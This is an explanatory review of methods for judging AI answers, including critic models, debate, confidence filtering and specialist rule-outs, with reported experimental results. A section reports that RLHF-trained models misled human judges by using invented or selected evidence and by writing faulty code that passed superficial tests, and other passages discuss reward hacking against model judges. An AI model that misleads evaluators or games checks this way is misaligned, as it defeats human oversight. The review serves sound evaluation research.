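Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built software to help US courts review default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. The courts review millions of these each year. The software checks each case against a fixed list of legal requirements and cites its evidence for each recommendation. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a long search through documents, which the software replaced with a citation that reviewers could look up. On these requirements, reviewers made up to 62 percent fewer errors and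 took up to 34 percent less time than without the software. Because the reviewers were trained users, the software mainly helps with the shortage of experts.

Explanations can also help non-experts if they have something reliable to check against. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), untrained people inspected electronic products by comparing each one with a picture of a faultless one. They overruled 79.1 percent of the AI's wrong predictions when they were shown explanations of its scores, and 65.8 percent when they weren't.

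In their second study, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers judge AI answers to 48 hard questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, written by the AI. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer also scored 73 percent. The quality of the list partly explains why it didn't help, since experts thought only about 40 percent of its points were likely to be useful.

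The participants also became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. They may have counted every true detail they found as support for the whole answer. An evaluator can test for this by having some judges do their research before they see the model's answer.

Splitting an answer into claims also multiplies false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound claims, and one rejected claim fails the whole answer, about a third of flawless 20-claim answers will fail. Checking claims one by one can also miss flaws in how they combine, such as recommending two drugs that are each right for the patient but dangerous together.

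### Critic models

A critic is a model that reads an answer, quotes suspect passages and explains what may be wrong with them. The person judging the answer can then check a few specific criticisms instead of the whole answer.

OpenAI tested this on code with a model, CriticGPT. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, which gave the researchers known errors to score against. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other programmers from the same pool did. Those programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

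Critic models also report bugs that don't exist. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques were more thorough than programmers working alone. They reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than the unaided programmers.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did the same for only 6 percent of the answers rated flawless. Part of that difference comes from selection, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. These answers had no answer key either, so some of the lower ratings may have been mistakes caused by the critiques.

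Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. Their judges were weaker models, not people, and the tasks were programming and logic problems with checkable answers. A critic improved the judging in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic told right answers from wrong ones better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's complaints instead of summarizing them. The judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

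Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently. But an evaluator can easily test both conditions before relying on a critic. The evaluator can score the critic and the judges separately on cases with known answers, and observe how often the judges check the critic's complaints.

### Debate over a hidden text

A critic may be wrong, and in a debate another model has the chance to say so:

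1. The evaluator gives two copies of a model opposite answers to defend.
2. Each presents its argument and evidence.
3. Each replies to the other, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A judge who has read the exchange picks an answer and states a level of confidence.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Most experiments compare debate with a single adviser, who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This is a weak comparison, because a good model in ordinary use recommends wrong answers much less often.

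In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. The debaters had the full story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Many of the human debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stories from the same collection, but all the debaters were AI models.

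| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Judges alone | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate made no difference to judges' accuracy with GPT-4 in 2023, probably because GPT-4 was bad at lying. When it was the only adviser and argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when a person did the same. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. Debate may therefore matter more as models improve.

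Many of the judges' mistakes also looked avoidable. In 46 percent of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after one round.

Hiding the story from the judge, however, makes these tests unusually favorable to debate, because a debater can settle a question by quoting a line the judge has never seen. A doctor judging an AI's diagnosis, by contrast, usually has the same patient record as the AI. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks with model judges. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. But when nothing was hidden, as in mathematics and logic, debate gave the judges little or no advantage over answering alone. When a text was hidden, judges who were allowed to read it did at least as well as those who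 saw only the debate.

### Debate with nothing hidden

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people without using a hidden text. They collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, taking three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

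| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The percentages for one judge imply a net gain of 15 right answers among 92 people, which is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

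Still, 57.6 percent is a poor score on a choice between two answers. If such judges labeled a yes-or-no test, and their errors were independent of the model's, each additional point of true accuracy would raise the model's measured score by only about 0.15 points. If the weighted votes were used as labels instead, it would raise the score by about 0.3 points.

Other results with human judges are also modest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 claims judged the claims correctly 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 78.5 percent for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants an argument for each answer before they questioned the model. Those participants scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent. Chance could explain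 the difference, although the arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which people using any such method had done better than people advised by a leading model that chose its own answer. The newer experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't make that comparison, because its adviser also had to defend an assigned answer. An evaluator considering debate should run the comparison first.

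Evaluators can use judges' confidence to help decide which cases to send to scarce experts. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments made with at least 75 percent confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 74.0 percent. In one version of the debates by Khan and colleagues, 65 percent of judgments met the same cutoff, and 94 percent of those were right.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

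Judging answers gets harder if training has taught a model to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then favors answers with high predicted ratings. People can give a wrong answer a high rating because it looks right, so training can favor such answers too.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect using questions about long stories and programming problems, both with known answers. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, with the text in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. After the models were trained with RLHF, people's approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 points, but the answers were hardly more often correct.

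In one of the story experiments, people accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65.1 percent afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried. People were also more often confident in their wrong verdicts, which makes confidence a less reliable way to filter verdicts.

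The models were small by today's standards, and judges with more time would probably have caught more errors. For programming, the training signal was whether a program passed two simple tests, which were only a stand-in for human approval. But nobody had set out to make the models misleading, so a developer's good intentions don't rule out the problem.

Training with a critic may reduce reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training went on, but they stayed accurate for much longer when a critic argued against each solution. The critics needed a word limit, because without one they wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every case. Whether human judges would benefit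 in the same way is untested.

### Testing judges with known wrong answers

Approval alone can't reveal whether a model has become more accurate or more persuasive:

approval = share right × acceptance of right answers + share wrong × acceptance of wrong answers

Take a model that is right half of the time. If judges accept 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, its approval is 60 percent. If a new version is no more accurate but judges accept 65 percent of its wrong answers, approval rises to 72.5 percent. To tell the two explanations apart, the evaluator needs wrong answers that are known to be wrong:

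1. Collect questions with answers that don't depend on the judges, such as diagnoses that a biopsy has settled.
2. Have the old and new versions answer them. Keep each version's wrong answers and mix in enough right ones that the judges can't assume an answer is wrong.
3. Give the answers to the judges with their usual help and time limit, without revealing which version wrote them.
4. Compare the share of wrong answers that the judges accept from each version.

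With 100 wrong answers from each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points. A rise as large as the one Wen and colleagues found would be obvious, but a rise of five points could be due to chance.

Errors that people insert into good answers are easier to collect than models' own mistakes, but they make a weaker test. McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally. Inserted errors also lack the supporting argument that a model might write for its own mistake.

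### Specialists who rule out one option

Some questions cross so many fields that no available person can answer them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask each specialist only whether the answer lies in their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't the heart. This helps as long as each specialist is reliable within their own field.

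1. The evaluator assigns each of the *K* possible answers to a specialist in that field.
2. For each question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer is theirs.
3. A "yes" supplies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option.
4. On the questions with a "no", the evaluator counts how often the model chose the option that the specialist ruled out.

Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *q* the share of those questions on which it chose the ruled-out option. The model is wrong on a share 1 − *A* of the questions. Each time, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and there is a 1 in *K* − 1 chance that the specialist ruled out that one. Therefore:

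q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

With four options, a model that chooses the ruled-out one 4 percent of the time has an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.04 = 88 percent.

The formula requires each wrong option to be equally likely to be the one ruled out. If a model is 70 percent accurate and always picks the same tempting wrong option when it errs, an even draw makes *q* 10 percent, and the formula gives the correct 70 percent. If specialists could choose which cases to comment on, they might mostly reject absurd options and rule out the tempting one only a tenth of the time. Then *q* would be 3 percent and the model would appear 91 percent accurate. Picking the specialist at random prevents this.

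Random selection doesn't protect against specialists' mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If specialists in the 88 percent example wrongly rejected one in 20 cases that belonged to their field, *q* would rise to about 5.4 percent and the estimate would fall to 84 percent.

Ruling out an option also gives less information than identifying the right answer. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (*K* − 2) / *A* ruled-out options, where *K* is the number of options per question and *A* is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.3 in the 88 percent example, but 71 for a model that is 20 percent accurate on questions with 16 options.

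Yin and colleagues tested the method on exam questions with known answers, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The middle column is based on enough ruled-out options to match the precision of at most a few hundred ordinary labels, and the last column combines both kinds of label.

| Test | Full answer key | Ruled-out options only | Both kinds of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
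| MedQA-USMLE (medicine) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |

The estimates are close on the first two tests but less close on GPQA, which has few questions. On 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, using only ruled-out options gave a standard error of about 16 points, which is too large to be useful.

No specialist took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from the existing answer keys, so the results confirm the arithmetic but do not show that a cardiologist can reliably rule out a heart problem in a case that nobody can diagnose.

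### When the answer is unknown

Evaluators need debate, critics and the other methods when the truth is unknown, but researchers test them on questions with known answers. For example, a person who hasn't read a story stands in for an expert who can't follow a superhuman model, and nobody knows how good a substitute that is. As a warning, Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that across four games simulating oversight, the supervisor succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

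Evaluators can test assisted judging under more realistic conditions by using questions whose answers will soon be known. Doctors with AI help could judge a model's diagnoses while biopsy results are pending, and investigators could judge flagged payments before the dispute period ends. The cases and the model are current, and nobody can have known the answers in advance. This method can't cover questions that will never be settled, or a treatment plan whose effects take ten years to appear.

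Evaluators can't check judges' accuracy on questions that nobody has answered, but they can at least measure how accuracy changes with difficulty on questions with known answers. If assisted judges are right on 85 percent of the easiest known questions and 60 percent of the hardest, evaluators have no grounds for assuming more than 60 percent accuracy on the unanswered ones.
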